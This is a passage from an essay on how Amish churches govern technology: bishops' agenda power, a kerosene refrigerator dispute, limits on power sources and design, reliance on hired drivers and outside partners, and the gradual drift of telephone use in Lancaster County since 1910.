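All baptised members, women and men, have an equal vote. Nolt adds that, according to anecdotal evidence, women's opinions are sometimes decisive. But men hold every office, so only men chair the members' meetings and confer as ministers. An equal vote gives people less influence if they have no say in whether a question is put to a vote. In December 2026, *As multiple sex abuse cases hit Amish country* (Smith, 2026) reported that Amish women in Holmes County were publicly challenging their male leaders on a far more serious matter than technology. Unbaptised teenagers have no vote, though they are often the first to own the devices under discussion.

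Writers disagree about how much the votes count. In his 2015 article, Nolt wrote that bishops "cannot make decisions for the church" but can affect the pace of change because they manage the agenda of members' meetings. A bishop can delay formal approval of something new or leave alone something that is already spreading. The Star's *What we can learn from the Amish*, a 2025 travel report whose writer met Nolt, describes a neater procedure in which any member may propose a technology, it is tried out in practice, the community votes, and the bishop has a veto.

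A bishop can block formal approval of a proposal by never putting it to the members. Nolt may well have told the reporter this. That power is weaker than overturning a vote the members have already taken, and it does little to stop people from using a device in the meantime. The 2015 article is better evidence because Nolt wrote it himself. The travel writer was not very careful with facts, and placed most of the Amish in Pennsylvania while giving figures that put about a quarter of them there.

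According to *The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology*, a LessWrong post about Friedman's book *Legal Systems Very Different From Ours*, people mostly go along with what the bishop says, which makes him "something like a dictator", but members who dislike his decisions can leave for another congregation. The post adds that the Amish might not consider this a fair description. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017) quotes Friedman's term for the arrangement, "competitive dictatorship", and his comparison with hotels and restaurants. Diners don't vote on the menu, but they choose where to eat, and the owner has to take that into account.

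How well the comparison works depends on how easily a member can leave. In some settlements, as Friedman explained in 2011, congregations with different rules overlap, and a family can change church without moving house. In others, each congregation has its own territory, so a family that wants different rules has to move. Slate Star Codex says that a congregation that shuns someone will also shun every member of any other congregation that takes him in. A member in good standing can therefore look for a more lenient church, but one who has already bought the forbidden machine may find that no other church in fellowship will accept him.

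The strictest churches are the hardest to leave because they shun more of the people who go. Members who stood to lose their family and friends would put up with a lot they disliked before leaving. Competition between congregations is therefore a plausible check on bishops in the Old Order mainstream but a poor one among the stricter Swartzentrubers.

Friedman worked from the published literature, while Kidder and Hostetler did fieldwork and set out to be sceptical. They argued that Amish leaders promote an ideal of harmony and consensus but behave quite differently themselves, above all in dealings with the government, where a few well-connected men settle matters that affect every congregation. Finding the same pattern in decisions about technology would have supported their argument, but they reported that whole congregations discuss new technology and make their own decisions about it.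 Their interviews are old and come from one county, but the finding is still substantial evidence against the idea that a dictator decides.

A bishop who gets his way can look the same from outside as one who follows his members' opinion. Members may vote with him because they respect him or because they fear him. He may also have asked their views beforehand and proposed only what they already supported. Neighbours tend to see only the announcement. When a New Order church in Iowa changed its rule, Swander (2025), in *Electric bicycles join horse-drawn buggies in Iowa Amish communities*, wrote that the bishop "has lifted the ban on bicycles". Tenner (2005), in *Plain Technology*, described each bishop as allowing some experimentation before he decides whether the Ordnung will permit an innovation. Either description might be accurate, or it might leave out a year of discussion among the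 members.

A better test is a case where a bishop and his members disagreed. According to Amish365, a website on Amish life and cooking, a persuasive bishop can often bring members round, but one who alienates too many of them will end up "a bishop without a church". Something close to the second outcome happened in northern Indiana in the 1980s.

### The kerosene refrigerators of northern Indiana

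Dachang Cong's 1992 article *Amish Factionalism and Technological Change*, which Ems summarises, studied a dispute over refrigerators that burn kerosene and so need no electricity. Members of the settlement generally favoured the refrigerators, but some church leaders opposed them. The argument caused a lot of tension, and many of the churches eventually accepted the refrigerators. One conservative bishop lost his position. A small group of members who could not accept the decision moved to southern Michigan, where they lived under stricter rules.

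Cong thought that accepting the refrigerators helped keep most of the community together because nobody had to give up what he called the key features of Amish life. He listed worship at home, buggies, horses in the fields, plain clothes in solid colours, and the absence of cars and electricity. Passers-by can see all of these, but only visitors to the kitchen see a refrigerator. The explanation is reasonable, though Cong chose his list knowing how the dispute had ended. Refrigerators do matter in some Amish churches. Families in the Andy Weaver churches, known locally as the Dan church, still use ice boxes, according to Amish Country Insider's *Dan Church Amish*.

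The case does not fit a dictatorship well. Bishops normally serve for life, and this one lost his office after opposing something most members wanted. Control of the agenda evidently has limits when enough people feel strongly. Friedman was right that people who lose an argument can leave, but here the people who left wanted a stricter church. Competition between congregations can make rules stricter or looser, and a settlement whose strictest members have moved away will probably accept the next change more easily.

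This is only one case, and a dramatic one. When a bishop quietly declines to raise a question for years, it rarely gets written about, so the published record probably understates how often bishops get their way.

The refrigerator is a typical Amish compromise, since the churches accepted the appliance but not the power line. Districts often allow a machine but restrict its power source, its design or where people may use it.

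### Limits on the power source

Compressed air is the most elaborate of the permitted power sources. Behind a woodworking shop near Lancaster, Kelly saw a diesel engine and generator the size of a dump truck. The engine drives a compressor, which fills a large tank with air. Pipes run from the tank to every part of the building, and a rubber hose connects each saw, sander or drill to a pipe. A mechanic converts an electric tool by replacing its motor with an air-driven one of suitable size. People call the system "Amish electricity". It began in workshops and then spread to houses, where it can run blenders, sewing machines and washing machines.

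Compressed air cannot run a television, so a furniture shop that powers its tools with it avoids the outside influence that the grid might let in and the compulsion that certain appliances encourage. The shop can also compete, because it makes furniture about as fast as its rivals.

It does much less to reduce dependence on outside suppliers. Somebody has to buy diesel for the engine, and the tools need precisely made parts. Kelly visited a strict Mennonite who made parts for air motors behind his house. The man travelled by horse and buggy and had no telephone, but he used electricity, and his 14-year-old daughter operated a $400,000 computer-controlled milling machine. Households living without the grid relied on that machine and on whoever could repair it.

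A workshop that makes its own power still depends on the market. Ems visited a bishop's furniture shop in northern Indiana that ran its lights and power tools from a diesel generator. During the interview, a lorry driver came in to ask which loading dock he should use. Even with the generator, the bishop relied on distant customers and hauliers as much as any other manufacturer.

Still, buying fuel is a different sort of dependence from being connected to a utility, because the owner can store diesel, change dealers and see how much he is using. Tenner reports that the 1998 ice storm that cut off the grid in Quebec had little effect on Amish farmers in neighbouring northern New York. A stock of fuel protects a farm against a failure that lasts days or weeks, but if deliveries stopped for good, the engines would stop once the stock ran out.

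Batteries are another permitted power source, and their low voltage can limit what people use them for. Kidder and Hostetler found that farmers in Lancaster County had accepted 12-volt electricity in their barns, though not in their houses, to meet the state's rules on cooling milk. The congregations considered this economically necessary for families to stay in dairy farming. This arrangement kept out household appliances but left the farm dependent on the milk buyer and the state inspector, who were the reason for the equipment.

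Inverters, which let batteries run ordinary appliances, undo much of this. By 2005, according to Tenner, bishops had generally permitted them in shops so that owners could use cash registers and typewriters. But inverters spread to houses too. Kelly saw an electric coffee pot powered by one, and a photocopier in the home-office corner of a family's living room. Compressed air cannot power a television, so the church doesn't have to check for one. Once a building has an inverter, the church has to rule on each appliance and trust members to comply.

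### Limits on design

Some churches allow tractors only with steel wheels, because rubber tyres would let a farmer drive one on the road like a car. The rule protects mutual dependence, since the family still travels at the speed of a horse and stays within reach of its neighbours. It hardly changes dependence on outside suppliers, because a steel-wheeled tractor needs as much fuel and as many spare parts as any other. With either kind of wheel, a tractor may also reduce the need for neighbours' help in the fields.

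Other churches permit engines to run farm machines but not to move them, so their farmers use horses to pull diesel balers and threshers across the field. An Amish bishop in Illinois explained the reasoning to Nolt: "When the horse gets tired, you have to stop." Using horses limits how long anyone can work and probably how much land one family can manage, which leaves more land for others. These farmers also have to buy diesel, but they can breed their own horses.

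In an example the LessWrong post takes from Friedman's book, a heater in the living room is acceptable because the family gathers around it, but central heating is not, because everyone can then retreat to a warm bedroom. The post describes the heaters as electric, which is surprising for people who refuse the public power line, so it may have this detail wrong. Both systems need fuel from outside, and the only difference the church cares about is whether people end up in the same room. Makers of modified phones and computers take the same approach, leaving out the functions that a church objects to.

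Design limits work even when nobody is watching. Steel wheels, for example, are just as uncomfortable on an empty road. But these limits require a design that prevents unwanted uses while allowing wanted ones. That is easy enough with a wheel, but much harder when one machine does many jobs with the same parts. Ems made a similar point about rule-making in 2014, writing that procedures suited to devices with few functions might need revision as devices took on more.

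### Limits on place

A church's decision depends as much on where a tool will be used as on the tool itself. In Nolt's account, the rules are strictest at the school, where most communities have only a clock, a heating stove and a hand pump for water. This keeps technology away from children and teaches them that it is not important. The home is allowed more than the school but still excludes most consumer devices, because children grow up there and the congregation meets there for worship, weddings and funerals. The rules are looser in the barn, looser still in the shop, and loosest on a distant building site. A church that forbids a woodworker to use power tools in his shop at home may let a contractor use a wider range of equipment when he builds houses for outsiders.

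These rules mainly protect people's dependence on one another within the family and the congregation. They also reduce compulsion, because a man who has to walk to the barn to use something will use it less on impulse. They don't reduce competitive necessity, and in a sense they exist to accommodate it, since the rules are loosest where Amish people earn money from outsiders. Dependence on outsiders also remains, but the church confines it to work, where a supplier's failure would hurt the family's income without disrupting its meals, evenings or worship.

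Tenner reports that some bishops go further and limit the size of the business itself, often making an owner sell a firm that has outgrown the limit. A workshop with ten employees can manage with simpler equipment than a factory with a hundred. It can also do without professional managers and heavy outside finance, and Tenner found that Amish owners often put their profits into cheap loans within the community. Of all these limits, the cap on size probably does the most to reduce competitive necessity, but a small firm must still match its rivals' prices and answer its customers.

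Rules about where a tool may be used work best for equipment that stays in one place. A diesel engine is too heavy to carry home each evening, and an air-powered saw works only as far as its hose reaches. But a builder takes his mobile phone home with him, so he has to keep to the rule himself by leaving it switched off.

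## Using a technology through other people

Many Amish arrangements let a member use a technology that someone else owns. This doesn't break the rule, which forbids only ownership. For example, a builder may borrow his hired driver's mobile phone during the day, but the driver takes it with him in the evening, so the builder never has it at home.

The wording of the rules leaves room for members to use technology through other people. Elizabethtown College's summary of the Old Order Ordnung lists "owning automobiles" as forbidden, so a member may ride in a neighbour's car. The rule on electricity is less clear. According to the summary, churches forbid "tapping" the public lines, and a shopkeeper who works under her landlord's electric lights uses power from those lines, even though she didn't connect the building herself.

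These arrangements keep the rule intact, but they make members rely on whoever owns the car or the building. A rough way to gauge that reliance is to ask what would stop if the owner withdrew.

### Hired drivers

In 1975 an Amish man asked his neighbour Carl Cisney for a lift to a welding shop. Cisney was unemployed and drove him as a favour. Other Amish men at the shop told him he could make a living by driving them to work, the supermarket and anywhere else they needed to go, and he did so for more than forty years. His wife told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019) that most of this driving began as favours to the Amish. Cisney made close friends among his passengers, who often invited the couple to weddings.

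Driving Amish passengers is now an established trade. Amish America's *Carl Cisney on 4 Decades of Amish Taxi Driving* describes the drivers as a mix of full-timers and retirees who want extra work. Kelly writes on The Technium that on one visit he watched a constant stream of grimy minivans full of bearded men pass an Amish school. The men were factory workers, who hire vans to take them to and from the factory.

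Some drivers work mainly for one customer. A reader of Amish America's *Forty Years of Driving The Amish in Lancaster County* wrote that his father-in-law, in Buchanan County, Iowa, drives a construction crew on most working days and bought a truck that could pull a trailer with all their tools. He drops the men off in the morning and picks them up in the evening, and if the job is close to home he drives other Amish passengers in between. Because he bought the truck to suit this crew, losing them would hurt him too.

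If one driver gave up, his passengers could presumably find another within a week or two. If every driver around a settlement stopped, most of the factory workers would have no way to get to work the next morning. The Amish also use hired drivers for medical trips, but these would suffer less because ambulances exist. Cisney once took a man to hospital who had nailed his foot to a barn beam with an air hammer. His workmates had cut the beam, and he arrived with a piece of it still attached.

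### A job 25 miles away

Suppose a crew of five has a building job 25 miles from home. Assume that a buggy averages 8 miles an hour, a little below its usual speed because of the hills and the weight of the tools, and that a van averages 40. The van driver is assumed to charge what Amish America lists for a Lancaster County driver in 2015, 90 cents a mile and $8 for each hour of waiting.

At 8 miles an hour, the 25-mile journey by buggy takes about three hours and eight minutes each way. The men would spend more than six hours a day on the road, and a horse probably couldn't keep that up for a week. Even at 12 miles an hour, the trip would take over two hours each way. The van takes 38 minutes. If the driver waits at the site for eight hours, he charges the crew $109, made up of $45 for the 50 miles and $64 for the waiting. Each man saves five hours of travelling and the crew saves 25, at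 a little over $4 an hour.

No builder would refuse that bargain, and without the van the crew could not do the job at all. If the men will travel for up to an hour each way, the van also extends their reach from 8 miles by buggy to 40 miles. The area they can serve grows with the square of the distance, so the van gives them 25 times as much territory. A firm that lost its drivers would lose 96% of that territory.

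These distances are realistic. Chadds Ford Live's *Blogging Along the Brandywine* (2017) describes an Amish crew that rebuilt a porch almost an hour's drive from home. The men did their farm chores before arriving at seven every morning.

The same fares have a very different effect on somebody who fancies a trip to the shops.

| Trip | Buggy, each way | Hired van, each way | Fare per person |
|---|---|---|---|
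| Crew of five, 25 miles, driver waits eight hours | 3 hours 8 minutes | 38 minutes | About $22 |
| One shopper, 5 miles, driver waits one hour | 38 minutes | 8 minutes | $17 |

The shopper pays almost as much as each builder does, but she has no day's wages to cover it and has to arrange the ride beforehand. With her own car, she would pay a dollar or two for petrol and leave when she liked. Without one, she will probably take the buggy, share the van with neighbours or stay at home. The ownership rule therefore barely limits travel to work, but it still limits casual trips, the kind that worried the Amish when they refused the car. It also limits poor families more than rich ones, since a prosperous business owner can afford to hire a van whenever he likes.

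### Landlords, majority partners and neighbours with telephones

The shopkeeper who leases a building with electric lights depends on her landlord and, through him, on the electricity company. If he ended the lease, she would lose her premises along with the lights. A landlord usually has to give notice, though, and a shop can manage without the grid. Ems's 2014 article repeats another researcher's description of a general store in an Amish community in Iowa that uses skylights, a refrigerator run by a petrol engine and a cash register run by a solar panel. A shopkeeper who lost her lease could set up something similar, at some expense.

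According to Nolt, a company in which non-Amish partners hold 51% may operate well outside the Ordnung. He considers this a variation on the distinction between access and ownership, because the Amish partner has had to give up significant control to people who can outvote him.

Ems came across a proposal for such a partnership. Her main contact, whom she calls Amos, was one of the six Amish owners of the shop that had installed a stock-control computer. On the day she visited, a co-owner phoned him to suggest bringing in a non-Amish "majority owner", who would know about computers and let them run a more technical operation. Amos found the choice difficult but supported it, and was relieved that someone else had proposed it.

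It would be unusually awkward if the majority partner wanted to leave. In an ordinary partnership, the others can buy his share. If these six men did that, they would own the whole company, and their church could presumably apply its rules to every computer in it. They would need to find another outsider or change how the business worked. The plan also shows that an outsider's 51% stake doesn't prove the Amish owners have lost control. They would choose the partner, and they wanted one because of the technology he would bring. If he left the important decisions to them, they would have given up very little control.

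Swartzentruber families in northern New York, who belong to the most restrictive affiliation, rely on outsiders much less. They do not speak into a telephone, so they ask non-Amish neighbours, including the anthropologist Karen Johnson-Weiner, to make calls for them. If she refused, a family would have to go to another house, and in an emergency the delay could be serious. But their work doesn't depend on a constant supply of calls. Each call requires a visit and a favour, and the neighbour hears what it is about, so the family has good reason to make few calls.

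### Websites, orders and bookkeeping

Ems's 2014 article is the most useful study of how business owners use outsiders, but it is very small. She interviewed five men on visits in spring 2011 and summer 2012. She spoke to four of them once each, for half an hour to two hours, and spent about ten hours with the fifth, Amos. She counts eight businesses among the five men but lists nine: three furniture makers, two shops, two construction firms, a restaurant and a repair business. Interviews with five men can show that an arrangement exists and how they justify it, but not how common it is.

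She borrowed the word "workaround" from research on hospitals, where it means getting a job done without following the official procedure, often because a new records system doesn't fit the work. She found two types among the Amish, who either limited their use of a technology or used it through a trusted outsider.

Limits on use let a member use a tool for some purposes but not others. A bishop called Leon told Ems that his church had recently begun to allow photographic identity cards. He needed a passport to travel to Canada for work, so his church treated the photograph as a "tool for work". He still thought that pictures of family members had no place on the walls of a home. The men also called mobile phones tools for work. But while Amos was showing Ems around, he used his phone to talk to his wife about their evening plans and whether he could pick up a bag of ice. The lapse was minor,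 but it shows how quickly a work phone gets used for other things when only its user enforces the limit.

Using a technology through a trusted outsider places another person between the user and the tool. Ems's interviewees hired drivers, had outsiders build their websites and place their advertisements, and relied on non-Amish people or young people to file their taxes and do their banking online. Amos compared this to wearing Amish clothes, which make it harder for him to go places he probably shouldn't. To misuse the internet, he would have to ask someone he knows to do it for him. This seems a much stronger restraint than a promise to use a phone only for work.

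In Ems's 2021 conference paper, she adds that many Amish businesses already paid others to handle transport, accounting and printing, so paying someone to handle the internet was a small step. The resulting dependence varies a lot with the arrangement:

- Carlisle Press, a publisher of Amish books, has chosen to stay off the internet, but Religion News Service reported that it had sold several hundred books to Amazon in a year and was glad to supply another online seller. If the online sellers stopped buying, it would lose some trade and keep its customers in 26 countries.
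- Some owners set up their websites from cubicles in public libraries, according to The Technium. If the library closed, they would have to find another computer before they could change a price.
- A furniture maker called Daniel had customers who moved all their ordering online. In Ems's later essay, he receives their orders through PcFreeMail, a service popular among the Amish that lets people exchange emails by fax machine. If it shut down, he would stop receiving those orders at once.

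Daniel's position is the weakest of these because his customers no longer order any other way and one company serves many businesses like his. He also lacks the personal relationship that makes a hired driver acceptable, since he may never meet the people who run the service. In return, he gets email without the rest of the internet, which matters to Plain people. Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite interviewed by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), described how hard it is to live a separate life when "everything is tied together", especially through the internet and smartphones.

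A deli owner in Lancaster County kept his accounts with pencil and paper instead. He told Michigan Public that he would love to have accounting software, because balancing his chequebook is a pain, but he was reluctant to buy a computer. No outside party can take his pencil and paper away, but doing the accounts by hand takes up his evenings.

Outsiders are also less likely to withdraw if they need the Amish. In *What The Amish Can Teach Us About Technology*, Markou (2015) recounts that Pennsylvania once wanted milk collected from farms every day, including Sundays. The Amish refused, and the state eventually agreed to two collections on Saturday because the Amish produced so much of the milk. Markou, then a doctoral student in law, is not a reliable guide to Amish rules, since he wrongly writes that no religious ordinance prohibits cars. The bargaining he describes is still plausible, but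 a single furniture maker has no such bargaining power over an email service.

### Dennis and his trucks

In *Virtually Amish*, Ems describes a construction company owner she calls Dennis. Amish America's *Amish On Using High Tech* reprints part of her account. Dennis owned trucks for his business but did not drive them. His company had a website, his wife used a smartphone at home to keep in touch with distant relatives, and he had taken a luxurious cruise ship to Europe several times. One of his three sons, who were all co-owners, had not joined the church, so he could drive the trucks and use design software to make advertisements.

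The usual arrangement is to hire a van that someone else owns. Dennis owns his trucks and decides when they leave and where they go, but he leaves the driving to others. The porch builders near Chadds Ford may have had a similar arrangement, since they travelled in what Chadds Ford Live calls "their truck", with an employee driving.

If the son, who is the outside party here, were baptised, the company would lose a driver and its designer and would have to hire someone for both jobs. Ems presumes that the business was not the reason he stayed out of the church, and nothing in her account suggests otherwise. Still, it is strange for an Amish family to rely on an arrangement that works best while a son remains outside the church. A milder form of this worry applies to the young people who do their elders' online banking, because any who are not yet baptised are practising skills that the church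 may later ask them to give up.

Ministers preached against new digital technologies, and Dennis told Ems that he "let it go in one ear and out the other". He consulted his own conscience instead. He said people realised that he and his sons could not run a multimillion-dollar business without the technology. The business let him support the community financially.

Dennis had a better argument about farming. He thought his settlement should have accepted new farm equipment twenty years earlier, because refusing it had pushed men into construction, and about a hundred crews now left the settlement every day to work among outsiders. Amish America's writer saw something similar in Allen County, Indiana, where churches permitted automatic milking machines and bulk milk tanks only in the 1990s. By then most of the men had moved into construction. The writer visited over 80% of the homes there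 in 2006 and could recall only a handful of dairy farmers. Land near Fort Wayne is expensive, so many of these farms might have failed anyway. But if Dennis is even partly right, a church that refuses a machine in the barn can end up with men riding a van to outside jobs every morning, which makes them more dependent on outsiders than the machine would have.

### Is it hypocrisy?

*Amish Integrity?*, a May 2026 post on the ethics blog Ethics Alarms, called the Amish "a cult without integrity regarding technology". The writer had read a magazine article about Amish people in Ohio who use AI, and argued that nobody can take such a group seriously while it refuses mains electricity, television and cars. The post compared Amish practice to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go.

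Most Amish don't regard technology as a tool of Satan, though the post is written as if they do. A reader's comment on the post makes a better argument. The reader thought that an Amish owner who takes on an outside partner is getting someone else to sin for him, and compared him to a Jew who relies on a non-Jew to do forbidden work on the Sabbath. The reader suggested that paying someone to do wrong for you is hard to distinguish from doing it yourself.

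A critic can strengthen the charge without mentioning sin, by arguing that the Amish benefit from cars while other people bear the social harm of owning them. Amish people say that the car scatters families and makes strangers of neighbours. If they are right, every van they hire comes from a household that has accepted this harm, and they are paying that household to keep accepting it. Nor could they recommend their practice to everyone, because if everyone gave up owning cars, there would be nobody to drive the crew to its job.

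The accusation about sin is fairly easy to answer. Church members promised their congregation to keep its Ordnung, but the driver made no such promise, and mainstream Amish churches do not think he does wrong by driving. The Sabbath comparison supports the Amish, since Jewish law does not require non-Jews to keep the Sabbath either.

The complaint that the Amish shift the burden to others is harder to dismiss. They can reply that their neighbours would own cars anyway and that they have never asked the rest of the world to live as they do. That is mostly true, although the driver in Iowa did buy a truck for his Amish crew. The reply answers the charge of hypocrisy, but in making it the Amish admit that their way of life works only among people who live differently.

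Nolt offers another defence, arguing that the distinction between using and owning is consistent because the aim was always to limit individual autonomy, and people who give up ownership also give up control. This fits the Swartzentruber family at a neighbour's door very well, and it fits the shopper who has to ask for a ride. It fits a daily work van less well, because a driver who comes at six every morning under a standing arrangement leaves the crew with nearly as much control as an owner would have, and it doesn't fit Dennis at all.

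Even where Nolt is right, he answers only the charge of hypocrisy. Depending on a driver may teach the Amish humility, but the driver is an outsider, so this dependence does not make them rely on one another, except when they share a van.

*The Amish, and Strategic Norms around Technology*, the LessWrong post about Friedman's book, argues that borrowing telephones or cars from non-Amish neighbours need not be hypocritical, because the important thing is to add friction to transport and communication. People use a thing less often when they have to ask, pay or wait for it. White (2023), in *Lindsay Ems, Virtually Amish*, reports the same reasoning among Ems's interviewees, who put "roadblocks" in the way of their devices to discourage mindless use.

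The shopper's $17 fare makes this believable, but neither the post nor the review reports how often anyone rides or calls. White also points out that Ems had no women and few young people to interview, the members whose casual trips and calls would be most worth counting. If friction works as its defenders expect, it protects mutual dependence by keeping people near home and reduces compulsion by putting a delay between the impulse and the act. It does nothing about competitive necessity, because a crew that rides to work every day in a van arranged by the owner meets hardly any friction.

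Both defences also assume that the church knows what its members are doing. Neighbours can see who gets into a hired van, and a church that objects can make a rule, as the Swartzentrubers did when they limited hired cars to emergencies. Ems had arrangements like this in mind when she wrote in 2014 that a workaround that spreads with the church's consent becomes an accepted way to deal with the outside world.

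Ems later used the same word for using such tools discreetly. A man called Noah and a business owner who worked on the internet every day told her that people used them "out of sight" and knew whom they could and couldn't talk to about it. Ems sees this as a way of respecting the community's values. In her later essay, she argues that members who own a mobile phone in a church that forbids it are not exploiting loopholes, because families and churches work out these choices through sustained conversation.

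That is difficult to accept if people avoid the subject with the members who would object. Discretion may spare feelings, but it also keeps the strictest members from weighing the device before the next communion. Ems gives the example of Ben, a 30-year-old office manager whose church allowed his flip phone, and who said he wouldn't show it to a neighbour whose church did not. Ben was being polite, but it is fair to call someone a hypocrite if he hides a phone from his own church, because he has broken a promise to the people he is hiding it from.

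Dennis is harder to classify because he seems to have hidden very little. People knew what his business used, the ministers disapproved, and nobody had made him stop. Amish America's writer has met other owners like him and describes them as closer to the edge of their communities, though in some progressive settlements their practices are the norm. Dennis's church has never agreed to his arrangements, so he depends on its patience as well as on his son and his customers. If the members lost patience, he would have to choose between his church and a business he says cannot run without the technology.

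## How practice drifts: telephones and computers since 1910

Dennis's ministers preached against his technology, but nobody made him give it up. When enough members are in his position, a church's practice drifts, meaning that it changes gradually without a collective decision while the rules stay the same. Drift is easiest to follow in the history of the telephone in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania. The Amish there took telephones out of their homes in 1910, and a century later most of their teenagers carried a phone.

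### The quarrel of 1910

Promoters founded fourteen telephone companies in Lancaster County between 1898 and 1912, according to *Sinful Network or Divine Service* (Umble 2003). Groups of four to six farms also strung their own wire along fence posts and shared a single line. One advertisement promised that a home telephone would give its owner "a social distinction in the country", which did not appeal to the Amish. A tract that circulated in the region called the telephone "a sinful network". But Plain people disagreed about the telephone, and several Mennonites and one Old Order Mennonite sat on the board of a local telephone company.

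Some Amish families had telephones on party lines, which several households shared, so anyone who lifted a receiver could hear the neighbours' calls. *Shunning The Telephone*, in Invention & Technology, quotes an Old Order man who wrote that in about 1910 a couple of women were talking about another woman, who had her receiver off the hook and heard them. The complaint reached the church, and the bishops and ministers concluded that people had better not have telephones if they were going to use them that way. Some members put their telephones away and others refused. The church lost about a fifth of its members in the split that followed.

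The evidence for this story is thin. Rheingold reports that Umble traced it to a memoir written in 1986 by an Amishman born in 1897, who would have been about thirteen at the time of the quarrel. The Old Order man quoted in Invention & Technology, presumably the same person, supposed that there were other issues besides the telephone. The people who left said the split was mainly over their unwillingness to practise shunning. Sources also disagree on the date. Rheingold puts the split in the 1920s, but the memoir and the World Religions and Spirituality Project's timeline both put it in 1910. Still, the gossip is believable, since the Amish were not the only people quarrelling over party lines. In the summer of 1906 a local newspaper printed a series of complaints about people who listened in on them.

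The Old Order Mennonites of the same county tried a compromise. In 1905 their bishop, Jonas Martin, forbade members to own shares in telephone companies but did not order them to give up their telephones. Two years later the oldest and most conservative deacon in his district begged him to avoid a split. Martin then agreed that members who wanted to telephone could "go and telephone and pay for it", and the ruling banned telephones only for the clergy. Umble writes that both groups still suffered divisions over the telephone. The two churches had openly made different choices about the same device, and the Amish leaders had learned that taking away something members already had could divide a church.

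### From the end of the lane to the basement

The Amish still occasionally needed to call a doctor or a vet, so groups of families put up shared booths at the ends of farm lanes or along fence rows. According to Amish America's *Amish phone booths*, the booth often stands near the road so that neighbours can reach it without coming far onto the owner's land, and the walk discourages unnecessary calls. An Amish man told Rheingold that his people also kept the telephone at a distance because they did not want to become the kind of people who interrupt a conversation at home to answer a call.

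The walk could be hard on people with urgent calls to make. The Seattle Times' *Technology calls* (2006) describes a 39-year-old Amish bishop who walked half a mile through the woods to call about his mother, who was in hospital with cancer. Another Amish man accidentally locked himself inside his phone booth and rang his vet, because none of his fellow members was near a telephone. In Loveville, Maryland, local Mennonites had relied on a public pay phone until somebody took it away, which pushed them towards having their own. A shed builder offered to make them a shanty with vinyl siding and two windows.

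In Lancaster County, Amish businesses brought the telephone indoors. Moses Smucker, who ran a harness shop there, told Rheingold that when he started in 1970 a telephone inside the building was not acceptable, even for a business. It became acceptable "through popular disobedience", he said, because more businesses put telephones in and the bishops did not stop them. Some owners still kept their telephones outdoors. Nolt found Amish advertisements that gave the best time to call as 6:30 to 7:00 in the morning, when the owner would be standing beside the telephone.

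Private telephones also came closer to the house. Peaceful Societies (2007), summarizing local newspaper interviews, reported that people were installing lines for their own use in heated sheds. One man guessed that at least half the Amish in the county had their own telephones and believed all of those had voicemail. A heated shed with voicemail removes much of the inconvenience that was supposed to keep calls short. The Associated Press (2014) reported that landlines were moving into basements. Erik Wesner, who runs Amish America, said in *Dialing long distance* that in some communities the shanties had "walked themselves up" close to the shop and even the home.

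Most of these moves could pass as compliance with a rule against telephones in the home, particularly in districts that had never settled how far away a telephone must stand. A telephone in the basement is harder to justify that way. In Bend Bulletin's *Amish still use the buggy, but smartphones are catching on* (2017), John, a 68-year-old woodworker near Lancaster, said his people could have a telephone, but not in the house. He also said that nobody could run a business without some use of a computer, and that the telephone was coming indoors anyway. "So how do you balance that?" he asked.

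### A mobile phone for the foreman

The first Amish mobile phones in the county appeared while the Amish were still moving landlines into their basements. A merchant told Rheingold that an Amish man who owned a painting business came to him within a year of his opening a cellular service, which would be about 1987. The man's bishop would not let him have a mobile phone personally but allowed him to buy one for his foreman to use in the company truck.

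More orders soon followed. The phone company normally required a driver's licence to open an account, which kept Amish customers from opening one for several months. It then changed its policy, and eventually told them to get state identity cards without photographs. By the late 1990s the merchant had sold the Amish hundreds of phones, mostly for business.

Nolt dates the builders' interest in cell phones to the early 1990s, when carpenters were building houses in new developments that had no landlines yet. One Amish man told him that landlines had been acceptable under certain circumstances, "and so cell phones kind of became 'okay 2.0.'" Some owners kept theirs in the shanty or left them overnight with a non-Amish neighbour, who recharged them. When Rheingold asked Donald Kraybill what the bishops would want to know, Kraybill suggested they would ask whether mobile phones would lead to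 telephones in homes, and then to fax machines and the internet, which is roughly what happened.

By 2007 the bishops strongly disapproved of mobile phones but did not know who owned one. Amish America's *Here comes Bishop Yoder…call me back later!* quotes their spokesman as wondering whether some people no longer respected church authority as they should. It also quotes an Amishman who knew of no district in Lancaster that allowed the phones. Yet a harness maker told the local newspaper that he used his constantly and no longer had a wired telephone. "I don't limit the cell phone to business transactions," he said. "That's kind of hard to do." Within twenty years of the painter's request, at least one owner had dropped every limit the painter's bishop had set.

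The telephone had also proved useful to the community after a gunman attacked the Amish school at Nickel Mines in October 2006, when people across the county used it heavily to share news and arrange support. A church that judges a tool by whether it brings members together would likely count this in the telephone's favor.

Nolt thinks much of the Amish world would probably have gradually accepted mobile phones if they had remained just portable telephones. But the phones gained text messaging, cameras and, especially after 2007, fast internet access. Most churches already treated the internet as taboo, and mobile phones now made it available at home.

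In 2014 an Amish business owner called Aaron told the Associated Press that his congregation had discussed mobile phones again less than two months earlier. Members worried about young people having handheld internet access, and there were "a couple ugly opinions". The meeting ended without a ruling. "We just kind of let it as we did before," he said. At a softball game that spring, an Amish girl laughed when a reporter asked whether the church approved of mobile phones. "They don't really say it's OK, no," she said.

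Three years later, many Lancaster Amish accepted smartphones at work but not at home. John's wife, Lizzie, complained to the reporter that people were bowing down to their phones at the table, and said this came close to idolatry.

The latest outside assessment comes from Allen Hoover, an Old Order Mennonite who sells computers to Plain businesses. In January 2026 he said that the Amish leaders in Lancaster County were still working through the question of smartphones and that he was "pretty sure there is going to be a big split". No report of a split had appeared by early December 2026, but one may be happening too slowly, one district at a time, for newspapers to notice.

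### Phones that do less

Some churches tried to stop the drift by offering members a different device. One such device is the black-box phone, an ordinary landline telephone attached to a black box that connects it to the mobile network. It runs on power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter. During Ems's fieldwork, a business owner showed her a version in a plywood carrying case that construction crews could take on the road.

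About a hundred crews left Joe's settlement every day and needed to make calls. Several ministers wanted members to give up the mobile phones many already had. They feared that private text messages would help people conduct affairs and that smartphones would tempt them to look at pornography. A black-box phone cannot send texts or reach the internet, and it is too bulky to carry around. The crew shares it, and everyone nearby can hear the conversation. Sharing such a phone deals directly with compulsion and secrecy while still letting a builder answer his customers. It does not reduce reliance on the phone company, but that does not seem to have worried the ministers much. Ems describes what the ministers hoped for but does not say how many people gave up a mobile phone.

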